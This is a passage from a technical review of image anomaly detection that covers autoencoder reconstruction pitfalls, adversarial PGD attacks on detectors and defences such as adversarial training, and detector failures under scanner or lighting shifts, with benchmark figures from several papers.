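Medical images contain much fine structure that varies between healthy people. Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score*, argue that errors from imperfect reconstruction can easily overshadow those from a lesion. *AREPAS* (2025) adds a second network that learns which differences between an image and its reconstruction are normal. It also generates the reconstruction from an edge map, which contains outlines but no pixel intensities, so the generator has to fill in the tissue from what it learned about normal anatomy.

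A single threshold also assumes that all normal inputs are equally hard to reconstruct. *ARES* (2022) shows that squared error is the right likelihood-based score if the residuals of all normal inputs follow the same bell curve. In practice, the typical error varies with an input's position in the latent space. If plain parts usually have an error of 0.01 and patterned parts 0.05, an error of 0.03 is high for a plain part but low for a patterned one. *ARES* therefore adapts the score to that position.

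### A learned range that is too broad or too narrow

In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) trace both errors to the learned range, the set of outputs the autoencoder can produce. They assume that normal data fall into several groups, each lying in its own subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent). The union of these subspaces contains the normal data and nothing else. Their join is the smallest single subspace that contains them all, and their meet is the set of directions they all share.

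A range as broad as the join causes "join blindness". Suppose one group of normal points lies along the horizontal axis and another along the vertical axis. The point (1, 1) belongs to neither group, but a linear network that reproduces (1, 0) and (0, 1) exactly must also reproduce their sum, so (1, 1) has zero reconstruction error. Only a non-linear network can reproduce both axes and still reject the points between them.

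If the code is too short, the network may instead keep the shared directions and discard those specific to each group, which Yamaç and colleagues call meet preference. They prove that this happens in the best-fitting linear autoencoder, under some simplifying assumptions, when

σ_W² > σ_C² / M

where M is the number of equally common groups, σ_W² is the variance along each shared direction, and σ_C² is the variance along each direction specific to one group. Suppose a factory makes ten products that share one direction with variance 1, and each also has a direction of its own with variance 5. Pooled over all ten products, each specific direction has a variance of only 0.5. A one-number code therefore keeps the shared direction and loses five-sixths of the variation within every product. The lost part reappears as error on normal items, and false alarms follow.

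In a small test on artificial data, a linear network that had learned the join had an average error of 0.143 on normal points and 0.136 on anomalies, for an AUROC of 0.456. A ReLU network had average errors of 0.244 on normal points and 1.624 on anomalies, and separated the two perfectly. A linear network with a one-number code had large errors on both, 1.386 and 1.435, and an AUROC of 0.422.

The geometry determines the score only if the network maps each input to the nearest point in its range, which an ordinary autoencoder is not guaranteed to do. When an edge is displaced, for example, the correct image may well be within the network's range, but the network returns a neighbouring one. The formal results also do not cover every case of extrapolation. Their subspaces extend without limit, so the sensor reading (100, 100) would count as part of the normal diagonal.

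Yamaç and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with 4, 5 and 7 as normal digits, this time scoring real images of the other digits. The two-number code of Bouman and Heskes gave an AUROC of 0.866, and a nine-number code raised it to 0.893. These figures average over large differences between digits. In another version, they trained a second autoencoder on the codes of the first and checked both the error in the image and the error in the code. They set the thresholds so that at least one check would flag about 5% of normal images. The image check flagged 96.5% of the 2s and 87.6% of the 8s, but only 12.3% of the 1s and 10.1% of the 9s.

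The 1s fit the account of join blindness well. Yamaç and colleagues had predicted that the first autoencoder would reproduce them, because their strokes lie within the range it needs for 4, 5 and 7, but that the second would not. The error in the code flagged 57.6% of the 1s. However, it flagged only 4.9% of the 9s, and 87% of the 9s passed both checks, perhaps because a 9 looks like a 4. So a detector with a respectable AUROC can miss most of the examples in some classes of real anomalies, even when nobody is deliberately searching for its weak points.

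### Good copies and good detection

A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes each input as a probability distribution over codes. During training, the decoder reconstructs the input from a code sampled from that distribution, while a penalty weighted by β pulls all the distributions towards the same standard normal distribution. A high β makes the distributions overlap, so nearby codes must decode to similar images.

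This smoothing can suppress an anomaly, but it also removes fine normal detail. Yamaç and colleagues tested a VAE on sharp photographs and on blurred ones that it was supposed to flag. It reconstructed the most strongly blurred images 9.4 decibels better than the sharp ones, with about a ninth of the squared error. Over seven blur tests, its AUROC averaged 0.133, far worse than chance, because the VAE consistently ranked blurred images as more normal than sharp ones. An ordinary autoencoder reconstructed sharp and blurred images almost equally well, and its AUROC was 0.568.

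Senellart, Solal and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Reconstruction-Detection Trade-Off in VAE-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, measured this trade-off on positron emission tomography brain scans, which show how much glucose each region uses. They trained on 545 scans from 302 healthy people. They then simulated the reduced glucose use typical of Alzheimer's disease on healthy scans, at two levels of severity, because no patient has a matching scan of the same brain without the disease. The original scan shows what a correct healthy reconstruction should look like, and the simulation shows which voxels (three-dimensional pixels) are abnormal.

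The experiment covered 12 kinds of VAE, combining four values of β from 0.1 to 100 with codes of 20, 64 or 256 numbers, each trained with five random seeds. Less constrained models copied healthy scans better but detected the simulated disease less well. The table gives results for models with a 64-number code on the milder simulation. The error ratio is the error of the "healthy" reconstruction made from a diseased scan divided by the error of the one made from the original scan, so 1 would be ideal. Average precision summarises, over all thresholds, the share of flagged voxels that are abnormal.

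| Model | Error on healthy scans (× 10⁻³) | Error ratio | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 1.14 | 1.48 | 48% |
| β = 10 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 51% |
| β = 50 | 1.26 | 1.37 | 56% |
| β = 50, raised in cycles | 1.22 | 1.35 | 56% |
| Sparse VAE | 1.20 | 1.31 | 56% |

Developers often choose the model with the lowest error on healthy data, because this requires no examples of disease. Here they would choose β = 1, the worst detector in the table. Senellart and colleagues also cite work in which models from early in training detected anomalies better than fully trained ones. In their standard benchmarks, Yamaç and colleagues instead chose models by their performance on known anomalies, but these are usually unavailable in one-class training.

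The last two rows show attempts to reduce the trade-off. One raises β from zero to its maximum several times during training, so that the model alternates between learning detail and smoothing its latent space. The other, the sparse VAE, adds noise to each number in the code in proportion to its size, which tends to reduce the decoder's reliance on unnecessary numbers. Its average precision also varied less across 30 seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points, against 3.3 for the model with β = 10.

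So far, all the evidence for better localisation comes from simulated disease. On scans of 50 people with Alzheimer's disease and 50 healthy people, every model had an AUROC between 0.806 and 0.81, with no significant differences between models. That test averaged each anomaly map into one score, so it could not show whether a model marked the right regions.

Diffusion models involve a similar trade-off. Pinon, Trombetta and Lartizien (2025) note in *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* that adding more noise to an image before removing it makes these models more sensitive to anomalies but less accurate at reconstructing normal tissue.

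### What the repairs achieve

Shortening an autoencoder's code is the simplest way to stop it from learning to pass its input straight through, but Bouman and Heskes still found their false digits with a code of just two numbers. Yamaç and colleagues improved detection by lengthening that code to nine numbers, whereas Senellart and colleagues found that tighter constraints helped. These results are compatible if the best code length depends on how many kinds of normal variation there are, which a developer cannot measure directly.

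A memory module restricts the decoder to combinations of stored codes from normal data, which limits extrapolation. According to Bouman and Heskes, it also severely reduces the network's ability to reconstruct inputs and complicates training. Poorer reconstructions of normal inputs produce more false residuals, so the module may reduce errors from extrapolation but increase false residuals. Yamaç and colleagues report a comparison on small photographs from CIFAR-10 in which an autoencoder with memory had an average AUROC of 0.585, hardly better than the 0.583 of a VAE.

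Other methods measure how far an input's code lies from normal codes. This works well as a second check in the sensor example, where the reading (100, 100) has a code of 100, far outside the normal range of 0 to 1. It cannot replace the reconstruction error, because (5, −4) has a normal code of 0.5 but an error of 20.25. Even the two checks together can fail where groups of normal codes border on each other. The blend of 0 and 1 lay on such a border, close to normal codes and with almost no error.

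The two checks also conflict during training. For a good reconstruction score, a diseased scan should decode to a healthy one, which is easier if its code lies among the healthy codes. Senellart and colleagues found that the models with the best error ratios separated diseased and healthy codes least. A detector based on distance in the latent space needs the two groups to be well separated. Pinon and colleagues therefore drop the reconstruction error as a score. They train the encoder together with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal codes, so that the codes suit the boundary. They report better sensitivity to small, faint brain lesions but acknowledge that no comprehensive study has compared joint with separate training.

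Training on synthetic anomalies addresses the cause most directly, since it penalises the network for reproducing anomalies. *Improved anomaly detection by training an autoencoder with skip connections on images* (2020) adds stain-shaped noise to clean images and trains the network to remove it. The resulting residual maps tended to show scattered spots and miss low-contrast defects. Using the network's uncertainty instead of the residual helped with faint defects on bottles and pills, but it could make high-contrast defects, such as those on carpets and cables, harder to locate.

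Results from Yamaç and colleagues suggest that synthetic anomalies can be useful for training even when they differ from the real ones. Pinon and colleagues object that the two must match, and that nobody knows the real anomalies in advance. Yamaç and colleagues use push-pull training, which slightly changes a normal input and trains the network to produce an output close to the original and far from the changed version. They trained the network on blur, sensor noise, resampling and compression, then tested it on photographs with rain or taken under water. The AUROC was 0.946 for rain and 0.967 for underwater images, compared with 0.440 and 0.295 for the ordinary autoencoder.

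On MNIST the same training barely helped by itself, raising the AUROC from 0.893 to 0.897, which is less than the variation between seeds. The AUROC reached 0.928 only when the training was combined with the second autoencoder and a penalty that favours codes with few active numbers. The mathematical guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods of the changes used in training, so a detector may still reproduce kinds of anomaly that nobody simulated. Bouman and Heskes criticise the developers of earlier methods that train on artificial anomalies for reporting better benchmark results without measuring how much of the gain comes from less extrapolation.

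Bouman and Heskes recommend searching every trained autoencoder for abnormal inputs that it reconstructs well. A grid over the latent space is enough when the code has two numbers, but longer codes require a search that follows the gradient of the error. The low-error regions can change between seeds and even between passes through the training data, so developers have to search the exact network they will deploy and repeat the search after any retraining.

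## Small worst-case perturbations and training against them

A detector can tolerate strong random noise and still give the opposite result after a deliberately chosen perturbation too faint for a person to see. Optimised noise also damaged reconstructed images more than random noise did. Networks that magnified small differences were especially vulnerable, though a detector can fail in the same way without magnifying them.

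### Why random noise rarely finds the harmful direction

Suppose a detector computes its anomaly score as a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1:

S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀

Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, so changing one pixel by 0.01 (about two and a half brightness levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255) moves the score up or down by 0.0001.

An attacker who knows the weights can brighten every pixel with a positive weight and darken every pixel with a negative one. The 10,000 contributions then add up to raise the score by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. If the signs are random instead, most contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. If the alarm threshold is 0.5 above a normal image's score, the attacker can cause a false alarm with half the allowed change. Random signs would need to have fifty times their typical effect to do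 the same, which in practice never happens.

This score is stable by the earlier definition. The attacker's change has an ℓ2 norm of √10,000 × 0.01 = 1 and moves the score by 1, so the Lipschitz constant is only 1. The damage is the sum of small contributions from many pixels.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove that robustness to random noise and weakness to chosen changes can occur together in an accurate classifier. In the simplest version of their model, the inputs have n dimensions and each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1. The centres of the balls lie a distance h on either side of a flat decision boundary, so the balls overlap heavily when h is small. If the points are spread evenly through the balls, the probability that a random change of length up to δ causes a wrong answer is at most

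(1 − (h / (1 + δ))²)^(n/2)

The probability that some change of length up to δ causes a wrong answer is at least

1 − ½(1 − (δ − h)²)^(n/2)

With n = 10,000, h = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, a random change causes an error for at most about 3 points in 100,000, while a chosen change of the same length causes one for all but about 2 points in a million. Along any one direction, a random point in such a ball typically lies only about 0.01 from the centre. Almost every point is therefore about 0.05 from the boundary, so a step of 0.1 straight towards the boundary crosses it. As with noise in a scan, a random step moves only about 1% of its length in that direction.

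In this model, the gradient of the training loss points directly toward the boundary, so an attacker can compute the best direction without a search. The same change also works on most other points in the class, so an attacker could compute one pattern and add it to every image.

To test whether real networks behave this way, Sutton and colleagues trained 45 networks, each to distinguish two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32-pixel colour photographs. For each image that a gradient-based attack could get misclassified, they tried 2,000 random changes at one, two, five and ten times the ℓ2 norm of the attack. Even the largest random changes mostly failed to cause a misclassification. In their aeroplane-or-cat example, the attack is hard to spot, while the random noise makes the aeroplane hard to recognise.

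Adding random noise to the training images (jittering) lowered accuracy considerably and did not significantly reduce vulnerability to small worst-case perturbations. Jittering had helped reconstruction networks more, probably because a classifier can be vulnerable without magnifying perturbations to an extreme degree.

Random noise tests can miss a classifier's vulnerability to small worst-case perturbations when there is a small gap between the classes. When Sutton and colleagues simulated two classes with no gap between them, random noise caused errors at a noticeable rate even in high dimensions.

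The theory holds the ℓ2 norm of the change fixed as the number of inputs, n, grows. Most tests of detectors instead limit the change to each pixel, so the permitted ℓ2 norm grows with √n. Sutton and colleagues warn that random noise need not become harmless in that case. Extra pixels still help an attacker more than they increase the effect of random noise. For example, if a linear score always has weights of size 1/√n, changing each input by 0.01 with random signs moves the score by about 0.01 whatever the value of n, but the worst-case choice of signs moves it by 0.01·√n. Under the same per-pixel limit, a 448 × 448 colour image allows 14 times the ℓ2 norm of a CIFAR-10 image.

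### Projected gradient descent in both directions

The standard search for worst-case changes is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from the original image, or from a random point within the budget, and repeats the step

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + y·a·sign(∇S(xₜ)))

Here S is the anomaly score, ∇S is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and a is the step size. The direction y is +1 for a normal image, to raise its score, and −1 for an anomaly, to lower it. The projection Π limits each pixel's total change to ε and keeps all brightness values valid.

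For the linear score, the gradient is the same everywhere, so a single step of size ε finds the worst change. This is the fast gradient sign method. A neural network's gradient varies from image to image, so testers use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes between ten and a thousand smaller steps and may restart from several random points. PGD can still miss a harmful change, and only a certificate can rule one out.

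Each direction causes a different failure. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, give the example of a car whose detector screens images before a classifier names the traffic sign. Lowering the anomaly score of a mailbox lets it through, and the classifier may call it a stop sign. Raising the score of a real stop sign makes the detector reject it, and the car may not stop. Earlier work had concentrated on disguised anomalies. Chen and colleagues attacked both anomalies and normal inputs, and found that classic detectors failed badly even when each pixel could change by at most 1/255, or one brightness level.

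An attack in both directions can push the AUROC far below 0.5. In the earlier example, the normal scores were 1, 2 and 4, the anomaly scores were 3 and 5, and the AUROC was 0.83. An attacker who can move every score by 2.5 can raise the normal scores to 3.5, 4.5 and 6.5 and lower the anomaly scores to 0.5 and 2.5. Every normal input then ranks above every anomaly, so the AUROC is 0. Reversing the detector's answers would not help the operator, because the attacker could reverse the direction of the changes too.

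### The re-evaluation of 2022

By 2022, researchers had proposed several defences for OOD detectors. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) retested them with PGD aimed directly at the detector's score. The normal images came from CIFAR-10, and the anomalies came from eight other datasets, including handwritten digits, flowers and places. They let PGD change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, or eight levels, which they argue does not change what the image shows.

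When the attack altered both normal and anomalous images, every earlier method in the main comparison did worse than chance (an AUROC of 0.5), and the best reached 0.415. A vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of patches) with a distance-based score fell from 0.995 to 0.000. The defence by Chen and colleagues, used with a confidence score, fell from 0.843 to 0.287.

Attacking both normal and anomalous images is a severe test because it effectively doubles the attack budget. The same defence kept an AUROC of 0.664 when the attack altered only normal images and 0.538 when it altered only anomalies. An attacker who wants to hide a defect has no reason to alter normal images, so these one-sided attacks may be closer to some practical threats.

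Earlier tests had made the defences look stronger, partly because they used small perturbation budgets or attacked only one group. Some also attacked the classifier that the detector protects instead of the detector itself. For example, the OSAD defence had a detection AUROC of 0.813 when the attack targeted the classifier, but only 0.544 when it targeted the anomaly score.

### Training as a contest

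Adversarial training exposes a network to worst-case changes while it learns. Its objective has a maximum inside a minimum:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y is now the label "normal" or "anomalous", L is the training loss and E is the average over the training data. For each batch of images, PGD searches for the changes δ that raise the loss most, and the training program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images.

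Training against attacks favours strong local evidence and discards faint, widespread evidence, even where the faint evidence is reliable. With the linear score, suppose a faint haze shifts every pixel by 0.005 in the direction of its weight and raises the score by 0.5. That rise is ample on unaltered images, but an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.01 can lower the score by 1. Now suppose a stain brightens 100 pixels by 0.3, and the detector gives a weight of 0.01 to those pixels and zero to all others. The stain raises the score by 0.3, and the same attacker can lower it by only 0.01. Detectors trained against attacks do worse on unaltered images partly because they discard faint evidence.

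No training can protect the faintest anomalies from an attacker who can change every pixel of both normal and anomalous images by up to ε. If a normal image and an anomalous one differ by at most 2ε at every pixel, the attacker can turn both into the image halfway between them, and any detector must then give them the same score. When ε is 8/255, this applies to defects that differ from sound material by at most 16 brightness levels.

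### The missing anomalies

Adversarial training was designed for classifiers with labelled examples of every class. A one-class detector is trained only on normal images, so PGD can generate normal images altered to look abnormal, but not anomalies altered to look normal. A network that gave every input the same low anomaly score would satisfy this training objective perfectly without detecting any anomalies.

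*Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) compares training with and without synthetic anomalies on MVTec AD, a benchmark of photographs of 15 kinds of product and surface. The paper's method, adapted to train without any anomalies, had an AUROC of 0.576 on unaltered images and 0.108 under attack. With synthetic anomalies, the figures were 0.891 and 0.751.

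Real images of other subjects can serve as anomalies during training, and Chen and colleagues used a large collection of them from the web. Such a collection needs filtering to remove normal examples, and it may bias the detector towards the kinds of anomaly it contains. Three later methods generate at least some of their anomalies.

ATD, the method that Azizmalayeri and colleagues proposed, uses a generator that turns random numbers into artificial image features. A second network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that features come from a normal image. The two networks train against each other:

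min over G, max over D of
E_normal[log min_δ D(f(x + δ))] + α·E_outlier[log(1 − max_δ D(f(x + δ)))] + (1 − α)·E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here f is an adversarially pretrained feature extractor, G is the generator and z is its random input. The first term trains D to recognise normal images even after the worst permitted change. The second does the same for real outliers, in this case photographs of food, and α sets their weight. The last term trains D to reject the generated features, which PGD does not alter because G is already trained to produce features that D classifies as normal.

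ATD needs the robust extractor. With an ordinary one, its AUROC when both groups were attacked fell from 0.693 to 0.029. In a two-dimensional illustration, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that training on altered outliers tightened the boundary around the normal data. A tighter boundary could protect better against disguised anomalies but make false alarms easier to cause.

COBRA, by Mirzaei and colleagues, makes anomalies by distorting normal images, so it needs no outside data. It applies at least two severe transformations to each image, such as shuffling pieces, pasting a patch elsewhere or blurring heavily. Some distorted images still look normal, as a rotated carpet does, so COBRA checks each one against a statistical model of normal images. It accepts the image only if it is less probable under this model than about 95% of normal training images, and otherwise tries again.

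COBRA then trains the network to give similar features to two slight variations of the same image, and different features to the image and its distorted counterpart. PGD alters the images to make both tasks harder. Ordinary contrastive learning separates every pair of different images, including two normal ones. Mirzaei and colleagues argue that training should focus instead on widening the gap between normal and abnormal images.

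### Attacks on the anomaly map

When a detector locates defects, an attacker can also target its anomaly map. *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) adapts PGD to raise anomaly scores in normal regions of the image and lower them in abnormal ones. A successful attack creates hallucinated structure on sound material and leaves the real defect unmarked.

The PatchGuard method needs training anomalies whose exact positions are known. It uses a separate image classifier to find the parts of a normal picture that matter for recognising the object. It then places a rectangle around a random point in those parts, between 5% and 30% of the image's width and height, and distorts only the pixels inside. The rectangle serves as the correct anomaly map.

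Nafez and colleagues train a vision transformer to score each patch of an image, using PGD to alter both the normal and the distorted training images. They add a penalty to encourage each patch to draw on information from many others. On MVTec AD, this penalty raised the detection AUROC under attack from 0.607 to 0.711 and lowered the clean AUROC from 0.893 to 0.881. Their mathematical argument for the effect is approximate, and the measured gain is better evidence.

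They also adversarially trained six earlier detectors. The best of these, GLASS, reached a detection AUROC of 0.267 under attack on MVTec AD at a budget of 8/255. GLASS already trains on synthetic anomalies, so these are not enough to make a detector robust, even with adversarial training. PatchGuard was trained with only 10 steps of PGD but stayed robust in tests with 1,000. Of five other attack methods, the strongest lowered PatchGuard's detection AUROC on MVTec AD to 0.692.

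| Detector | Test data | Budget | Clean AUROC | AUROC under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATD | CIFAR-10 against eight other collections | 8/255 | 0.943 | 0.693 |
| ATD | CIFAR-100 against eight other collections | 8/255 | 0.877 | 0.553 |
| COBRA | MVTec AD | 2/255 | 0.891 | 0.751 |
| COBRA | Average of ten datasets | 2/255 or 4/255 | 0.841 | 0.658 |
| PatchGuard, detection | MVTec AD | 8/255 | 0.881 | 0.711 |
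| PatchGuard, detection | Average of eight datasets | 8/255 | 0.893 | 0.741 |
| PatchGuard, localisation | Average of eight datasets | 8/255 | 0.948 | 0.811 |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods. COBRA's result on MVTec AD looks better than PatchGuard's, but COBRA was tested with a quarter of the perturbation budget. ATD was tested on different images.

COBRA's carpet result also shows that PGD did not always find the worst change. The reported AUROC for carpets is 0.607 on unaltered images and 0.849 under attack. An attacker can always leave an image alone, so the true worst-case AUROC cannot exceed the AUROC on unaltered images. Replacing 0.849 with 0.607 would lower COBRA's average on MVTec AD from 0.751 to about 0.735, and the search may have failed similarly in other categories.

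All these results assume that the attacker can compute gradients of the detector itself. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues computed the changes using other detectors and applied them to ATD, its AUROC stayed between 0.865 and 0.928, even with both groups altered. But they used only the one-step method for this test.

### Detectors built on foundation models

Many recent detectors need no training on the product they inspect. They use a vision foundation model, a large network that has already learned general-purpose features from a huge collection of images. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, studied a detector of this kind built on Meta's DINOv2. The detector stores the features of every patch in a few normal reference images. It scores a new image by measuring each patch's distance to the most similar stored patch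 and averaging the largest 1% of these distances. With four reference images, it reached an AUROC of 0.975 on MVTec AD.

PGD does not work well directly on this score, because the nearest stored patch keeps changing as the image changes, which makes the gradient erratic. Khan and Krawczyk therefore trained a small network that takes a patch's features and predicts the distance to the nearest stored patch, and ran PGD against its predictions. At a budget of 8/255, 20 steps reduced the detector's AUROC to 0.258. On VisA, another industrial benchmark, AUROC fell from 0.912 to 0.249. The detector's general-purpose features, learned from many images, evidently did not make it robust.

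Adversarial training of DINOv2 would defeat the purpose of a detector that works from a handful of images, so Khan and Krawczyk left the model unchanged and added two defences around it. The first scores eight slightly shifted copies of the image and takes the median score at each position. DINOv2 divides its input into a fixed grid of patches, and an attack optimised for that grid loses some of its effect when the image moves by a few pixels. The second is a small network trained on the reference images, with added noise and PGD perturbations, to restore altered features to their original values.

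Together, the defences raised the AUROC under attack on MVTec AD to 0.762 without lowering it on clean images. The restoring network alone was slightly better at detection (0.784), but adding the shifted copies greatly improved the anomaly map.

Those figures come from attacks that did not account for the defences. Khan and Krawczyk also ran an adaptive attack, which computes gradients through the restoring network and averages them over many random shifts. It lowered the defended detector's AUROC on MVTec AD to 0.671, which is a fairer measure of the protection. On VisA, the AUROC was 0.618 under standard PGD and 0.625 under the adaptive attack. On MPDD, a benchmark of metal parts, it was 0.594 under standard PGD and 0.554 under the adaptive attack.

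Even these figures may be overestimates, since both attacks target an approximation of the score. Using 1,000 steps at the same budget, Nafez and colleagues reduced PatchCore to 0.039 on MVTec AD. PatchCore is an older detector that also compares patches with stored normal ones, but it uses different features, so the attack alone may not explain the difference.

Khan and Krawczyk report that their method is more robust than PatchGuard for detection on MVTec AD, scoring 0.762 against 0.683. Their PatchGuard figure comes from their own run and is lower than the 0.711 that Nafez and colleagues report. The comparison also uses standard PGD, and the advantage disappears under the adaptive attack. On VisA, PatchGuard was clearly more robust even in Khan and Krawczyk's own run, scoring 0.758. Four reference images and a fixed model can therefore recover much of the robustness that full adversarial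 training provides, but not reliably all of it.

### The price on unaltered images

To measure how much adversarial training lowers performance on clean data, Mirzaei and colleagues also trained COBRA without attacks. Its average clean AUROC over ten datasets rose from 0.841 to 0.907, but its robustness fell.

The gap is wider against the best ordinary detectors. On MVTec AD, GLASS without adversarial training has a clean AUROC of 0.999, and PatchGuard has 0.881. GLASS therefore misranks about 1 in every 1,000 pairs of an anomalous and a normal image, and PatchGuard misranks about 119. Nafez and colleagues describe such a loss as a slight decrease that most researchers consider acceptable. Under attack, GLASS falls to 0.067, below PatchGuard.

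Which detector is better depends on whether anyone can alter the images. In a factory with a secure camera feed, using the detector trained against perturbations would mean many more errors every day in return for protection against an attack that may never come. The theory of Sutton and colleagues also suggests that ordinary sensor noise is unlikely to fall in the worst direction by chance. Where outsiders supply the images, an AUROC near 1 on unaltered images is weak evidence that the detector will work on altered ones.

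The defended few-shot detector loses less clean AUROC, at most about 0.02 to 0.03 with four reference images, because its features are unchanged. But it is less robust than PatchGuard on two of the three benchmarks in the same comparison.

### Anomalies unlike the synthetic ones

The benchmark results partly answer the objection that synthetic anomalies must match real ones, which also applies to robustness. PatchGuard was trained without real scratches or tumours, yet it kept an AUROC of 0.810 under attack on brain scans with tumours. ATD was trained on photographs of food, and its figures are averages over eight datasets that were not used in its training.

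However, COBRA's performance depends heavily on the choice of synthetic anomalies. Mirzaei and colleagues tested this by replacing only its distorted images. In the MVTec AD tests, the real anomalies are mostly small defects. In the ImageNet tests, the detector learns one kind of object and should flag all others. Both sets of tests used a perturbation budget of 2/255. Each cell gives the clean AUROC, then the AUROC under attack.

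| Synthetic anomalies | MVTec AD | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.576 / 0.108 | 0.728 / 0.325 |
| Rotated images | 0.614 / 0.129 | 0.827 / 0.582 |
| Patches pasted elsewhere in the image | 0.862 / 0.708 | 0.675 / 0.434 |
| Images from a text-to-image model | 0.686 / 0.364 | 0.873 / 0.641 |
| COBRA's distorted images | 0.891 / 0.751 | 0.852 / 0.570 |

Rotation gave almost no robustness for small defects but worked well for unfamiliar objects. Pasted patches, which look rather like defects, showed the opposite pattern. COBRA's own distortions were best on MVTec AD but came third on ImageNet under attack. A developer with only normal images cannot run this comparison.

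An average can also hide a product on which the distortions do not work. COBRA's AUROC under attack on MVTec AD ranges from 0.995 for metal grids to 0.364 for screws, so an attacker who changes each pixel by at most two brightness levels can still make the detector worse than chance on screws.

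## Changes of scanner, lighting and population

A detector can fail without an attacker, for instance after a hospital replaces a scanner or a factory replaces a lamp. Random noise is rarely in a harmful direction, but an ordinary shift often changes many pixels in the same way. Suppose that 6,000 of the 10,000 weights in the earlier linear score are 0.01 and the other 4,000 are −0.01. If a new lamp brightens every pixel by 0.05, the score rises by (6,000 − 4,000) × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1, which is twice the margin between a normal image and an alarm.

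### Shifted scores and overlapping scores

A change in conditions can shift all of a detector's scores together, or it can make normal and anomalous scores overlap more. A new threshold corrects for the shift but does not reduce the overlap.

Suppose the scores of normal inputs follow the standard bell curve, N(0, 1), and the threshold is 2.33, so 1% of normal inputs raise an alarm. Anomaly scores follow N(3, 1), and the detector catches about 75% of anomalies. A new scanner then adds 2.33 to every score, which raises the false-positive rate to 50%. The scores keep their order, so the AUROC within the new condition is still 0.98, and a test that reported only AUROC would miss the problem. Raising the threshold to 4.66 restores both the 1% false-positive rate and the 75% detection rate.

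If the new scanner lowered every score by 2.33 instead, false alarms would almost disappear, but the detector would catch only about 5% of anomalies. Operators would soon notice the 50% false-positive rate caused by raised scores, but they could easily mistake a lack of alarms for a lack of faults.

A new scanner can also make normal and anomalous scores overlap more, for example by blurring the images. Suppose the blur leaves normal scores at N(0, 1) but lowers the average anomaly score from 3 to 1. The AUROC falls to 0.76. At the old threshold the false-positive rate is still 1%, but the detector catches only 9% of anomalies. To catch 75% again, an engineer would have to lower the threshold to about 0.33, and 37% of normal inputs would then raise an alarm.

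Recalibration also requires enough normal inputs from the new condition and a way to identify which condition each input comes from. If a hospital uses the old scanner and the one that adds 2.33 to the anomaly score equally often, with a single threshold, anomalies from the old scanner have to score higher than normal scans from the new one. The AUROC over the mixture is then about 0.91, although it is 0.98 on each scanner.

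### Darker and smaller images of correct products

Efe and Temizel (2026) measured the two effects separately in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*. They used photographs of five products from MVTec LOCO, a benchmark in which the anomalies are missing, extra or wrongly combined parts, such as two pushpins in a compartment meant for one. They darkened the test images by 20%, 40% or 60%, or shrank them by 5%, 10% or 15% and filled the border by repeating the edge pixels. Neither change adds or removes a part, so a correct product remains correct.

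They first computed the AUROC within each of the six changed conditions and took the average. The difference between this average and the AUROC on clean images measures the damage from overlap. They then randomly assigned each test image to one of the six changes or to no change, and computed a single AUROC for the mixture, averaged over 100 random assignments. About six in seven pairs of a normal and an anomalous image in the mixture come from different conditions, so any further drop comes mainly from scores that move between conditions. In the table, a point is 0.01 of AUROC.

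| Detector | Clean AUROC | Average within changed conditions | All conditions mixed | Points lost to overlap | Points lost to shifted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 0.977 | 0.750 | 0.681 | 22.7 | 6.9 |
| SALAD | 0.964 | 0.856 | 0.623 | 10.8 | 23.3 |
| LogSAD | 0.892 | 0.775 | 0.739 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| PatchCore | 0.754 | 0.683 | 0.657 | 7.1 | 2.6 |
| New classifier, full training | 0.949 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
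| New classifier, no brightness or zoom changes in training | 0.932 | 0.928 | 0.925 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The four existing detectors in the table all score an image at least partly by its distance from normal examples, and they lost between 9.7 and 34.1 points in total. CSAD and SALAD were the best on clean images and lost the most. LogSAD scored higher than both under mixed conditions, so results on clean images were a poor predictor of performance under those conditions.

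CSAD and SALAD need different remedies. About two-thirds of SALAD's performance loss came from shifted scores, which a separate threshold for each lighting and camera position could correct. Most of CSAD's loss came from overlap between the scores of normal and anomalous images, which no choice of threshold could fix. Shrinking the images by 5% lowered its AUROC from 0.977 to 0.747. SALAD's real losses may be larger than those in the table, because Efe and Temizel had to give it maps of the product's parts computed from the clean images.

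They suggest that these detectors fail because their normal examples show each product under one lighting setup and from one camera position. A darker or smaller part lies far from every normal example, even when it is the right part in the right place. At the strongest settings, CSAD and SALAD gave most normal images a higher anomaly score than the median for anomalies in clean images.

### Training on anomalies under the same lighting

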